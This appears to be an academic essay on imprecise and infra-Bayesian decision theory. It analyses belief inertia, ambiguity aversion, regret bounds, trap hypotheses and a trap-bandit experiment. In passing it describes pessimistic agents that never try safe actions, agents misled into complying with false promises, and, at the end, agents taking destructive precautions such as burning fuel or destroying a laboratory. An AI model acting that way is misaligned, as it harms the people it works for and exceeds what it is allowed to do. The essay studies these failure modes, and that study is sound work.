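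Joyce accepts the result. In a passage quoted in Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, he writes that "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about how data should change one's beliefs, and someone in total ignorance has no such views. He also mentions that people who don't share his commitment to the evidence could avoid the result by excluding priors that rule out a whole range of biases from the start, and requiring every starting forecast to lie within some narrower interval, such as 0.2 to 0.8.

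Vallinder proves that restricting the starting forecasts to an interval doesn't work, because it doesn't limit how slowly they change. For any record of tosses and any number inside the interval, some permitted prior has that number as its forecast after the tosses. Vallinder then suggests bounding the ratio between a beta prior's two parameters, $st$ and $s(1-t)$, but this also restricts only $t$. If the ratio can be anything from 1/4 to 4, starting forecasts lie between 0.2 and 0.8. A prior with $t=0.2$ and $s=10{,}000$ still has a forecast of 0.2005 after 7 heads in 10 tosses. Learning requires a bound on $s$, which Walley's model has.

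Joyce could perhaps accept inertia about one mysterious coin, but Vallinder argues that Joyce's view implies inertia about almost everything. Evidence about chances constrains probabilities only conditionally. If you learn that the chance of rain is 0.3, each member of your set must give rain a probability of 0.3. Before you have any evidence, nothing fixes how probable the different chances are, so your set includes members that give rain almost any probability. The same holds for every other proposition that is neither necessarily true nor necessarily false. Learning the chance of rain would help, but you would need evidence for that chance, and your opinions about it are inert too. Vallinder concludes that, on Joyce's view, your probability for a proposition should stay completely open unless your evidence logically entails that the proposition is true or that it is false.

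Someone in this position could still judge four heads in a row more likely than five, since this holds for every member of the set, but they could not make many other sensible comparisons. Susanna Rinard argued in 2013 that complete openness conflicts with plausible judgements about which of two things is more likely, and that it prevents learning.

One reply is that the stubborn priors cause the problem, and a precise Bayesian could adopt one too. Vallinder grants that inertia is an objection to Joyce's version of the view, not to sets of probabilities in general. But a precise Bayesian is at most permitted to adopt a stubborn prior, whereas Joyce's principle requires everyone to include all such priors in their set. This difference seems real, and it makes the principle hard to defend.

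Most of the other replies change the set or add structure to it. An agent could drop any member that gave the evidence a probability below some fixed threshold, but this can leave the set empty. If the threshold is 0.01 and the agent learns the exact sequence of ten tosses all at once, every fixed bias fails, since even the best-fitting one gives a particular sequence with 7 heads a probability of only 0.002. If it learned the same tosses one at a time, most biases would survive. Epstein and Schneider avoid the empty set by comparing each theory with the best one, which always passes.

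Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, answers the problem with rules that apply to the set as a whole instead of to each member. Lyon (2017) treats sets of probabilities as a model of vague belief and considers how this bears on the problem. Bradley (2022) says in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that inertia doesn't arise for a large class of imprecise beliefs. Vallinder also mentions a proposal by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin to weight the members by how well the evidence supports them. After 500 heads and 500 tails, extreme forecasts would remain in the set but count for little. A prior mixture of laws works in much the same way, since the agent weights its laws and evidence can shift those weights.

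These replies can make an agent learn about the coin, but none of them removes its fear of lever B. Belief inertia comes from having too many priors, when an agent with any one of them alone would learn. With the levers, even a single precise prior never changes, so removing imprecision doesn't help. The agent will change its beliefs only if it gets a different kind of data.

### Evidence that a pessimist does not gather

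Whether an agent's ignorance shrinks over time often depends on whether it has to act to get the data. Epstein and Schneider apply their rule to an investor who is unsure of the average return on shares. With $\alpha=0.1$ and the volatility of American shares between 1926 and 2004, the part of the average return that the investor can learn is uncertain by about 3.4 percentage points a month either way after one year of data, and by about 0.4 after 79 years. As the range narrows, the investor becomes more willing to buy. But the investor can read share prices in a newspaper without owning any shares, whereas an agent can see what lever B does only by pulling it.

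Pessimism can deter an agent from experimenting even when the experiment is harmless. Suppose one lever is known to give a reward of 0.5 a day, and a new one gives either 0.2 or 0.9 a day forever. A single pull reveals which, and the agent can always go back. With $\gamma=0.9$, trying the new lever is worth 0.9 if it is good and $0.1\times0.2+0.9\times0.5=0.47$ if it is bad. A Bayesian tries it if the probability that it is good exceeds 0.07. A maxmin agent without weights compares 0.47 with 0.5 and never tries it. At $\gamma=0.99$, it compares 0.497 with 0.5 and still refuses.

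If the agent thinks the probability of a good lever is between 0.05 and 0.6, it uses 0.05. The experiment is then worth 0.49 at $\gamma=0.9$, which is too little, but 0.52 at $\gamma=0.99$, so a more patient agent runs the experiment. More patience does not help with lever B, because the punishment the agent fears lasts forever.

Economists call uncertainty about which probabilities are correct ambiguity, and they have models for agents that dislike it to different degrees. In the smooth model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, the agent has a weight $w_i$ for each hypothesis but passes the values through an increasing function $\phi$ before averaging them:

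$$V(\pi)=\phi^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,\phi\bigl(V(\pi,\mu_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

If $\phi$ is a straight line, this is the Bayesian average. The more sharply $\phi$ bends downwards, the more a low value under one hypothesis counts against a policy. In the limit, the agent follows the maxmin rule over every hypothesis with positive weight.

With $\phi(x)=x^{1/k}$, pulling lever B is worth $0.8(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is again the weight of the punishing hypothesis. Always pulling A is worth 0.5 for every $k$, since both hypotheses agree about it. The agent therefore tries B only if $p$ is below the following limits:

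| Aversion to ambiguity | Largest $p$ at which the agent tries B |
|---|---|
| None ($k=1$, Bayesian) | 0.375 |
| $k=2$ | 0.209 |
| $k=4$ | 0.111 |
| $k=20$ | 0.023 |
| Maxmin limit | 0 |

The more the agent dislikes ambiguity, the wider the range of starting beliefs that keep it on lever A forever. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) proved more generally that, in games that people play repeatedly, the set of self-confirming equilibria expands as players become more averse to ambiguity. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's act is best given that player's beliefs, and nothing the player observes contradicts those beliefs, although they may be wrong about acts the player never tries.

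Experience removes ambiguity unevenly. Someone who has played the same way for years knows how well it works on average, but may still have little idea how well the alternatives work. Aversion to ambiguity therefore lowers the value of the untried acts but not the familiar one, so the player has less reason to switch.

Battigalli and colleagues illustrate this with a choice among three options. A player can stay out and receive slightly more than 1, say 1.2, or enter one of two games. In both games, the player and an opponent each pick heads or tails, and the player wants the picks to match. The low-stakes game pays the player 2 for a match and 1 otherwise, and the high-stakes game pays 4 for a match and 0 otherwise.

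A Bayesian player expects at least 2 from the high-stakes game, because one of the two picks must have at least an even chance of matching. In equilibrium, the low-stakes game yields 1.5 on average. A Bayesian who kept playing it would learn this and switch, so a Bayesian can settle only on the high-stakes game.

A moderately averse player can get stuck in the low-stakes game. Suppose the player knows that this game pays 1.5, and thinks that opponents in the other game either always pick heads or always pick tails, with equal probability. Either pick in the other game then has a value of 4 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other. With $\phi(x)=\sqrt{x}$, the player values either pick at only $(0.5\times2+0.5\times0)^2=1$, which is less than 1.5, so they stay in the low-stakes game.

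A maxmin player may not play at all. While staying out, the player learns nothing about how opponents behave, so the worst case for any pick is 1 in the low-stakes game and 0 in the high-stakes one, both below 1.2. Staying out depends on the player being unable to randomise, since a fair coin toss between heads and tails would guarantee an expected 2 in the high-stakes game.

The theorem also assumes that players observe their own payoffs. Without that assumption, even a familiar act can remain ambiguous. For example, an agent may never see whether it has found the snake or the treasure chest, no matter how often it goes left.

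An equilibrium result does not show whether agents who can experiment would end up in such a position. In *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017) studied a single agent that plans ahead, may experiment and uses the smooth model. They proved that the agent's acts and beliefs settle down with probability 1. The final act is the best one for a single period given the final beliefs, and those beliefs include only hypotheses that the act cannot distinguish from the truth. Long-run behaviour is therefore self-confirming even after deliberate experiments. They call acts on which an agent gets stuck in this way "certainty traps". Their examples show that greater aversion to ambiguity tends to reduce experimentation and makes the agent less likely to settle on the objectively best act.

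Their framework includes a simple case in which a third of the balls in an urn are black and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. In each round, the agent bets one euro on a colour and learns only whether it has won. If 60% of the balls are yellow, betting on yellow is best. But a maxmin agent that considers every proportion possible gives yellow and green each a worst-case chance of 0, so it bets on black. It wins a third of the time, as it expected, and learns nothing about how many balls are yellow. If it could see the ball after each draw, it would learn how common yellow balls are even while betting on black.

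The trap experiment by Aryal and colleagues shows that an agent can learn something true and do worse because of it. Their infra-Bayesian agent learned from its results which arm gave a reward more often. But that arm could also cause a disaster in a risky world, so the agent avoided it once it had identified it. This is why the agent pulled the worse arm so often, even when most worlds were safe.

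## When learning makes the prior irrelevant

An agent too pessimistic to try lever B never collects the evidence that would correct its pessimism. In many other settings, an agent can safely try everything because it can recover from any mistake. Its starting weights then affect how long it takes to behave well, but not whether it eventually does. Learning theorists make this precise by comparing a policy's value with the best value any policy could achieve.

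### Regret and learnable classes

The regret of a policy $\pi$ under law $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_i(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}\underline{V}_i(\sigma)-\underline{V}_i(\pi).$$

Both terms are worst-case values, so Murphy picks the worst possibility separately for each policy. If the law is an ordinary environment, Murphy has nothing to pick, and regret is the value the agent forgoes. For example, always pulling lever A has a regret of 0.3 under the ordinary hypothesis and 0 under the punishing one.

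An agent that has to learn cannot avoid all regret. Suppose one of two arms gives a reward of 1 a day and the other gives 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A day on the wrong arm lowers its value by $1-\gamma$, which is 0.01 when $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.0001 when $\gamma=0.9999$. A class of laws is therefore called learnable if some family of policies, one for each discount factor, has regret that tends to zero under every law in the class as the agent becomes more patient, that is, as $\gamma$ tends to 1.

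What an agent must learn depends on which laws the class contains. In the bandit where an unknown mechanism keeps picking new reward probabilities, they lie between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. If that is the only law in the class, always pulling arm 2 has no regret. If the class also contains an environment where the probabilities stay fixed at 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, the same policy has a regret of 0.3 in that environment, however patient the agent is. An agent that learns the larger class therefore has to try arm 1.

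### Why the weights stop mattering

The main theorem, as Matolcsi presents it in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, concerns agents that use a prior mixture of laws:

*Take a countable learnable class of laws and any prior that gives each of them positive weight. For each $\gamma$, let the agent follow a policy that is optimal under the prior mixture. Then its regret tends to zero under every law in the class as $\gamma$ tends to 1.*

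The proof rests on the expected regret, which averages the regret under each law using the prior weights:

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{Reg}_i(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\max_{\sigma}\underline{V}_i(\sigma)-V_{\text{prior}}(\pi).$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on $\pi$, so the policy with the highest value under the prior mixture also has the lowest expected regret. Because the class is learnable, some family of policies has vanishing regret under every law. Its expected regret vanishes too, because finitely many laws carry all but a tiny share of the weight and regret never exceeds 1, so the remaining laws add at most that share. The optimal policies have expected regret no higher than this family's.

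A bound on the expected regret also bounds the regret under each law. No term in the average is negative, so $w_i\,\mathrm{Reg}_i(\pi)$ is at most the expected regret. If the expected regret is 0.0001, the regret is at most 0.001 under a law with weight 0.1 and at most 0.1 under a law with weight 0.001. Under a law with weight 0.0001 the bound is 1, which is no restriction. Greater patience lowers the expected regret, and eventually the bound is small even for laws with very little weight.

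An earlier example shows how this works. One lever pays 0.5 a day, and a new one pays either 0.2 or 0.9 a day forever. If the agent gives weight $g$ to the better possibility, trying the new lever once has a value of

$$0.9\,g+(1-g)\bigl[(1-\gamma)\,0.2+\gamma\,0.5\bigr].$$

This exceeds 0.5 when $g/(1-g)$ exceeds $0.75(1-\gamma)$. An agent with $g=0.001$ therefore tries the lever once $\gamma$ is above about 0.9987. A smaller positive weight raises this threshold, but the threshold stays below 1, so a sufficiently patient agent still tries the lever.

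The theorem does not extend to the Knightian mixture. An agent that holds the same two possibilities without assigning them weights never tries the new lever, however patient it is. If the new lever is the good one, the agent's regret stays at 0.4, even though the class is learnable.

### Heaven, hell and lever B

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior gives every computable environment positive weight and still makes the agent follow a chosen policy. Matolcsi calls a prior with positive weights "non-dogmatic", so even the dogmatic prior counts as non-dogmatic by that definition. This does not contradict the theorem, because the class of all computable environments is not learnable.

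The choice between heaven and hell is enough to prove this. In environment $E$, a first step to the left brings a reward of 1 forever and a first step to the right brings 0 forever. Environment $F$ swaps the two. A policy that starts left with probability $q$ has a value of $q$ in $E$ and $1-q$ in $F$, while the best possible value in each is 1. Its regrets are therefore

$$\mathrm{Reg}_E=1-q,\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_F=q.$$

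They add up to 1 for every $\gamma$, so at least one of them is always 1/2 or more, and no family of policies can bring both to zero. Every environment is also a law, so an infra-Bayesian agent facing the same pair of environments cannot bring both to zero either.

Either environment would be learnable alone. In $E$, for instance, the agent only needs to go left. The difficulty comes from having both in the same class, and any larger class that contains both has the same difficulty.

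Lever B creates a similar conflict, and delaying the first pull does not resolve it. Let $D$ be the expected share of the agent's discounted future that remains when it first pulls B, with $D=0$ if it never does. Under the ordinary hypothesis, the agent earns 0.5 before that pull and at most 0.8 afterwards, so its regret is at least $0.3(1-D)$. Under the punishing hypothesis, it earns nothing after the pull, so its regret is $0.5D$. Regret under the ordinary hypothesis can approach 0 only if $D$ approaches 1, but then regret under the punishing hypothesis approaches 0.5.

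The same thing happens with the punishing twins in Leike's version of the dogmatic prior. Suppose a policy $\pi$ earns a substantial reward in some environment but falls well short of the best value there. An agent that keeps to $\pi$ has regret in that environment, but one that departs from $\pi$ early enough to avoid this regret loses most of the reward from $\pi$ in the twin. A prior can rely on this conflict only if the class contains both the environment and its twin.

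A temporary punishment is different because the possible loss from testing it shrinks as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose pulling B might stop all rewards for 500 days, after which A works again. The agent then loses at most $0.5(1-\gamma^{500})$ by pulling B once, which is 0.497 at $\gamma=0.99$, 0.024 at $\gamma=0.9999$ and 0.0025 at $\gamma=0.99999$. The ordinary hypothesis and the 500-day punishment therefore form a learnable class.

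Even a class with punishments of every finite length is learnable. By another theorem in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. Each finite subset here is learnable because it has a longest punishment, so the agent can pull B, wait out that punishment if necessary, and go back to A. In the theorem's proof, the agent prepares for more hypotheses as it becomes more patient.

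But the theorem doesn't specify how patient the agent must be. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the ordinary hypothesis and to a punishment of a million days. Its effective lifespan is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is only 10,000 days at $\gamma=0.9999$. The punishment is then effectively permanent, so the agent stays with A. At an effective lifespan of ten million days, pulling B is worth about 0.63 and the agent tries it. A prior with more weight on longer punishments would raise the required lifespan further. In practice an agent's patience is fixed, so the prior can still determine whether it tries B.

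### Classes that an agent can learn

The simplest learnable laws are infra-bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among arms. Each arm has a credal set, and Murphy can pick any distribution from that set whenever the agent pulls the arm. Matolcsi proves that every class of infra-bandits is learnable.

Let $c_a$ be the lowest expected reward that the law allows for arm $a$, and let $c^*$ be the highest of these guarantees. The agent usually pulls the arm with the best average reward so far. It also keeps trying every other arm, less and less often but without ever stopping. Whatever Murphy does, each pull of arm $a$ has an expected reward of at least $c_a$, so after many pulls the arm's average reward is very unlikely to be much below $c_a$.

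The arm with the best guarantee thus keeps an average of about $c^*$ or more, and the agent prefers another arm only if that arm has done at least as well. The share of time the agent spends on experiments shrinks toward zero, so its overall average ends up at about $c^*$ or higher. The policy doesn't use a prior or even a list of laws.

Murphy can try to lure the agent, but he has to pay for it. Say arm 1 guarantees 0.3 and arm 2 guarantees 0.4, and Murphy makes arm 1 pay an average of 0.7 for the first thousand pulls and 0.3 from then on. It takes another 3,000 pulls for the arm's average to fall to 0.4, at which point the agent leaves if arm 2 has paid its minimum. Over those 4,000 pulls it has earned 0.4 on average, exactly what arm 2 guaranteed. (This ignores discounting, which makes the early rewards count for slightly more.)

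Infra-bandits have no lasting states, so the agent's actions can't change what the law allows next. An infra-POMDP (POMDP stands for "partially observable Markov decision process") drops this restriction. The world is in one of several hidden states. After each action, Murphy chooses the distribution of the next state from a credal set that depends on the current state and the action. The agent sees only an observation that the new state determines.

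Kosoy proved that a class of infra-POMDPs is learnable if every law in it has finitely many states and is communicating. A law is communicating if, for any two states, the agent has a policy that takes it from one to the other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the law. Suppose pulling B jams the levers, and each repair attempt works with a probability that Murphy picks between 0.1 and 0.5. The agent will get the levers working again with probability 1, and in the worst case this takes ten attempts on average. If the range started at 0, Murphy could keep the levers jammed forever, and the law would not be communicating.

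### Regret bounds without a prior

Learnability alone doesn't guarantee any particular rate of learning. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) derives rates for a broad class of problems. In each round, the agent picks an action, sees an observation and uses a known function to calculate its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions over observations. The environment may choose a different distribution from that set each round, and its choice may depend on the whole history.

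They measure total regret over $T$ rounds without discounting. If $c^*$ is the highest reward per round that a hypothesis guarantees, the regret is $Tc^*$ minus the agent's expected total reward in the worst environment that fits the hypothesis. They call a class of hypotheses learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret below a constant times $T^p$ for some $p<1$, so that the regret per round falls towards zero.

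Their analysis uses a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient, which they adapted from earlier work on ordinary probabilistic models. The agent has an estimate of what each action leads to. Some hypotheses could produce observations very close to that estimate, so acting on it yields little information against them. The coefficient measures how much reward the agent could be missing if one of these hypotheses is true, once it has chosen the best mixture of actions for earning reward and telling hypotheses apart. Write $\mathrm{dec}(\varepsilon)$ for this amount, where $\varepsilon$ sets how close a hypothesis must be to the estimate to count fully. The regret is then at most

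$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}\!\left(\sqrt{\beta/T}\right)+\alpha+2T\delta.$$

Here $\beta$ limits the total error of the agent's estimates, $\alpha$ limits how far they overstate its rewards, and $\delta$ is the chance that either limit fails.

If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the estimates are good enough, the class is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can learn the class in this sense. Even for a learnable class, the upper and lower bounds on how fast regret grows can differ. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and estimation errors are negligible, the upper bound grows as $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound as $T^{1/2}$.

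The estimates come from a simulated prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor. A bettor whose hypothesis is true profits when the market's forecasts conflict with it. Because total wealth is fixed, the forecasts cannot stay wrong for long. Another bettor profits whenever the market overstates the agent's reward. For a finite class of $N$ hypotheses, the error limit $\beta$ is $\ln(2N/\delta)$. With $\delta=0.01$, going from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises $\beta$ only from 12.2 to 19.1, even though each hypothesis's bettor starts with a thousandth as much wealth. Where learning is possible, a low starting weight can therefore add little to the error limit.

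Appel and Kosoy applied this theory to two kinds of problem. One is robust linear bandits, where each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the probabilities of observations. Their bound for these problems grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and in proportion to the dimension of the hypothesis space, whereas Kosoy's earlier bound grew with the square of the dimension.

They also considered robust Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the state and the environment picks the next state and reward from a credal set. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, they proved a regret bound of

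$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{H^2S^3A\,T}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With ten steps, five states and two actions, the expression comes to about $158\sqrt{T}$. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, that is 0.16 per episode after a million episodes and 0.016 after a hundred million.

The result assumes that each episode begins afresh and that there are finitely many states and actions. It also assumes that each hypothesis allows some behaviour of the environment that keeps the expected remaining reward in an episode to at most 1, whatever the agent does. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it remains open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ in this setting.

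These bounds hold for every hypothesis in the class at once, so they don't depend on a prior over it. Episodes make this possible. If a punishment for pulling B ended with the episode, the agent would lose at most one episode's reward out of $T$ by testing B once.

### Choosing the class

A sceptic can reply that the designer has only moved the prior dependence into the choice of hypothesis class. Leaving a hypothesis out gives it a weight of zero, which no evidence can raise. For example, whether the agent ever pulls lever B can depend on whether the designer included the punishing hypothesis. The general assumption that every mistake is reversible is also false in the real world, where agents can die.

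The guarantee can also be empty when the agent needs it. Suppose the agent's class consists of infra-bandits, but in the actual world all rewards stop after the first pull of B. An infra-bandit is true of this world only if it allows lever A to give a reward of 0, since A does give 0 after the agent pulls B. Every true law in the class therefore guarantees only a reward of 0. An agent that pulls B and gets nothing forever has no regret under any of them, though it could have received 0.5 a day by staying with A.

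However, the choice of class gives a designer much less control than a dogmatic prior does. If two designers agree on a learnable class but disagree about the weights, their agents may act differently. But if the agents are patient enough, both will do nearly as well as possible under whichever law is true.

The class doesn't have to contain a complete description of the world either, and several of its laws may be true at once. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret on the whole class earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true law guarantees. If arm 1 pays off 70% of the time, the law with the wide ranges is true and guarantees 0.4. A law that puts arm 1's chance at 65% or more is also true, and guarantees 0.65. The agent therefore averages at least about 0.65 in the long run, even though neither law gives the exact rate.

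A designer sometimes has good grounds for excluding traps. A simulator with a reset button starts each episode afresh, and someone who built the levers may know that B cannot damage A. The exclusion then rests on knowledge that the agent lacks. In an open world, nobody has such knowledge about every act. The sceptic is therefore right about irreversible harm, where a designer's decision to include or exclude a threat can determine what the agent does. The objection is weak for hypotheses that the agent can test and recover from, because a designer can include them all and let the agent learn which are true.

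### Worlds that no hypothesis describes

Low regret under every hypothesis in a class does not ensure sensible behaviour outside it. In an example from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, action X always gives a reward of 1 and action Y always gives 0. The agent also sees a stream of bits unrelated to its rewards. Its hypothesis class contains only ordinary bandits, in which the chance of each bit depends only on the latest action. One possible policy plays Y as long as the bits run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and plays X forever after the first exception.

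If the bits are fair coin tosses, each new bit has a one-half chance of ending the pattern. The policy's regret is then $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma/2)$, or about 0.02 at $\gamma=0.99$. For a coin with any other fixed bias, the regret is at most about 0.022. The regret goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so this policy learns the whole class. But if the bits alternate forever, the policy plays Y forever and earns nothing.

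Laws can rule out some failures of this kind. Suppose each 0 the agent observes is worth 10 points, and playing X earns 1 point more than playing Y. The bit at each position is 0 if the position is divisible by a square number greater than 1, and 1 otherwise. No law with finitely many states describes this sequence fully, but a simple one describes part of it. Under that law, the bits at positions divisible by 4 or 9 are 0, and Murphy may choose the rest.

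Suppose a policy plays Y whenever the record so far matches the square-free pattern. Under this law, Murphy could show a 1 at every free position, and the agent would average 4.33 points per step if it played X. Murphy could instead produce the square-free pattern, which has slightly fewer 1s, so that the agent plays Y and averages only 3.92 points. Murphy prefers the lower score, so the policy has a regret of 0.41 points per step under this law. An agent that has learned a class containing this law cannot have that regret.

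This protection holds only if Murphy has a reason to exploit the flaw. If the pattern contained many more 0s than any law in the class required, Murphy would lose more by producing it than the agent would lose by playing Y. The agent's regret under those laws would then be low, so the guarantee would not determine how the agent behaves.

### False promises

The Bayesian agent that obeys messages in Morse code fails even though its prior has full support on a learnable class. The points are as before, so an agent that complies with a message plays Y and loses 1 point per step. Each message promises a long run of 0s later, but the bits don't depend on the agent's actions.

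Suppose that at step $t$ the agent gives the current promise a probability of 1/2. Playing Y costs it 1 point now and would bring 10 points at step $10t$ if the promise is true. It complies if the discounted expected gain exceeds the discounted cost:

$$\tfrac12\cdot10\,\gamma^{10t}>\gamma^{t},\quad\text{that is, if }\gamma^{9t}>\tfrac15.$$

Taking logarithms, and remembering that $\ln\gamma$ is negative, gives

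$$t<\frac{\ln5}{-9\ln\gamma}\approx\frac{\ln5}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\approx\frac{0.179}{1-\gamma}.$$

The agent therefore complies for about 18% of its effective lifespan, which is about 179 steps at $\gamma=0.999$ and nearly 17,900 at $\gamma=0.99999$. These steps carry about 16% of the total discounted weight in the agent's value, and that share does not shrink as the agent becomes more patient.

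None of the agent's hypotheses contains a trap, since each promise concerns a finite stretch of time that becomes negligible as $\gamma$ tends to 1. The theorem applies to this class of hypotheses, but the class does not include the world that keeps sending false promises. An infra-Bayesian agent can fail in a way that Matolcsi considers very similar. If most of its weight is on laws that force Murphy to keep his promises, and few other laws would have him send messages, the agent treats each new message as evidence that he must keep his promise this time.

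### Touching the stove again

People learn that a hot stove burns without having a theory of everything else, and infra-Bayesianism should allow an agent to do the same. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives reason to doubt that the existing guarantees achieve this. Suppose an agent has burned its hand many times, then sees the rain stop and finds a coin in its pocket. It expected Murphy to make everything outside its laws go badly. If this good luck is worth more to the agent than avoiding a burn, Murphy would not have arranged it just to get the agent burned. The guarantees then don't constrain what the agent does next, and it might touch the stove.

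An example from Kosoy's reply shows the gap. Good weather is worth 1 point and touching the stove loses 0.1. Under a law that lets anything happen, a policy of touching the stove only after good weather is optimal for a patient agent. Murphy can make the agent touch the stove only by allowing good weather, which would give the agent 1 point and take away only 0.1. In the worst case, therefore, the weather is always bad and the agent never touches the stove.

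Kosoy at first described the behaviour as exploration. He argued that scientists who mixed chemicals might also have looked foolish, and that an agent that never tries unpromising acts cannot learn. Matolcsi answered that the agent had already finished exploring the stove and should not lose the guarantee because the weather changed. Kosoy agreed that low regret alone does not rule out touching the stove, but expected a natural algorithm to touch it only if some plausible hypothesis implied that it should.

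Kosoy then considered one stronger requirement, that the agent should settle on a policy that stays optimal when a little random noise affects the environment. With noise, the weather is sometimes good by accident, and touching the stove afterwards only does harm. Kosoy withdrew this proposal because two laws, one narrower than the other, can both be true and have different optimal policies. A narrower law might even make good weather depend on touching the stove.

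With a rich enough prior, there may always be some hypothesis on which touching the stove does good, so perhaps the agent never fully learns not to touch it. That would be the opposite of the problem with lever B, where the agent can't rule out harm from an act it never tries. Occasional burns would also be compatible with vanishing regret, as long as they became rare enough.

Matolcsi considered adding laws that limit how badly unrelated events can go, so that good luck would no longer be surprising. For example, a law could require at least 35 good observations in every 100 steps. But a world with longer and longer runs of good and bad observations would break every law of that form. Limiting the agent's total discounted loss would avoid this problem, but the law would have to depend on $\gamma$, and learnability could fail.

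For example, under one possible law, the stove burns the agent $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ times and then turns things to gold. At $\gamma=0.999$ that means 500 burns, and at $\gamma=0.9999$ it means 5,000. Testing this law always takes half the agent's effective lifespan, however patient the agent is. If the number of burns were fixed, at 10,000 for example, a patient enough agent could test the law in a small fraction of its effective lifespan.

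### A trap that an agent can survive

The trap bandit that Aryal and colleagues tested in 2026 illustrates these distinctions. At the start of each run, the program randomly chose which arm was better and whether the world was risky. In a risky world, the arm that gave a reward more often could also give −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no weights to the safe and risky families.

Some of the Bayesian agents were greedy, always choosing the arm with the highest expected reward. Others used Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acting as if it were true. Each regret below is the total for a run, measured against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

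| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a disaster | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy, prior of 1% on risk | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson, correct prior | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson, prior of 1% on risk | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
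| 1% | Greedy, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson, correct prior | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 pulls in which each pull of a trapped arm had a 1% chance of disaster and added 9.6 to expected regret. An agent that pulled the trapped arm until its first disaster would have a 63% chance of one within 100 pulls, close to the 65% for the greedy agent with the wrong prior. Disasters cannot happen in a safe world, so the first one corrects the agent's prior at once.

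The agent loses 1,000 points but can use the other arm from then on, so the trapped arm is not a trap in the technical sense, and the class of safe and risky worlds is learnable. In a much longer run of a million pulls, the greedy agent with the wrong prior would take 100 pulls on average to hit its first disaster. Its expected regret would be about 960, or less than 0.001 per pull.

The infra-Bayesian agent has the opposite problem, because it avoids the better arm in a safe world. It therefore gets no evidence that the world is safe, and it loses 0.4 per pull for as long as the run lasts, which would come to about 400,000 over a million pulls. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret grows linearly with time. The learning theorem does not apply to this agent, because the agent combines the safe and risky families without weights.

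The experiment thus shows that the infra-Bayesian agent has an advantage in short runs over agents with a badly wrong prior. This advantage also depends on the hypotheses that the designers supplied. If they had left out the risky family, all the infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses would have ruled out a disaster, and it would have pulled the better arm throughout. Its expected regret in a risky world would have been close to 960.

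Adding a threat could also do harm. Suppose the designers had included a third family of worlds, in which the worse arm carries the 1% risk. Once the agent knows which arm is better, the worst case for a single pull is $0.7-10=-9.3$ on the better arm and $0.3-10=-9.7$ on the worse one. An agent that picks the arm with the higher worst case would choose the better arm, which is the dangerous one in 99% of the worlds where its caution had helped.

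## When skeptical scenarios paralyse an agent

The agent in the trap bandit had only a few hypotheses, and one more threat would have been enough to send it to the other arm. An agent in an open world can imagine far stranger threats. A skeptical scenario is a possibility that fits everything someone has observed but makes their ordinary beliefs badly wrong. In an example from Wolfgang Schwarz (2026), a man seems to be typing on a laptop in a café but is really Napoleon, directing his troops on a battlefield. A harmless-looking keystroke could then be an order to charge, so an agent that judges every act by its worst possible outcome seems unable to type anything.

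The usual complaint is that skeptical scenarios paralyse a pessimistic agent. "Paralysis" here can mean being indifferent between all acts, sticking to one act, or taking burdensome precautions against an imagined enemy.

### Indifference, clinging and precautions

Suppose an agent's unweighted set of hypotheses includes, for every possible act, one in which a hidden superintelligence destroys everything if the agent performs that act. Every act then has a worst-case value of 0, so the hypotheses give the agent no reason to prefer one act to another.

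Clinging occurs when the set contains no threat against one particular act. Suppose an agent has eaten porridge every morning, and its set contains, for each other food, a hypothesis that the food is a deadly poison, but none in which porridge becomes one. If porridge is worth 0.5, the worst case for porridge is 0.5 and the worst case for every other food is 0, so the agent eats porridge forever. The agent could also cling to a dangerous act, such as driving at full speed, if the designers forgot to include any hypothesis in which that act causes harm.

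An agent that takes destructive precautions may be very active. It might burn its own fuel so that an imagined enemy can't use it, or destroy a laboratory because it doesn't understand the laboratory's data.

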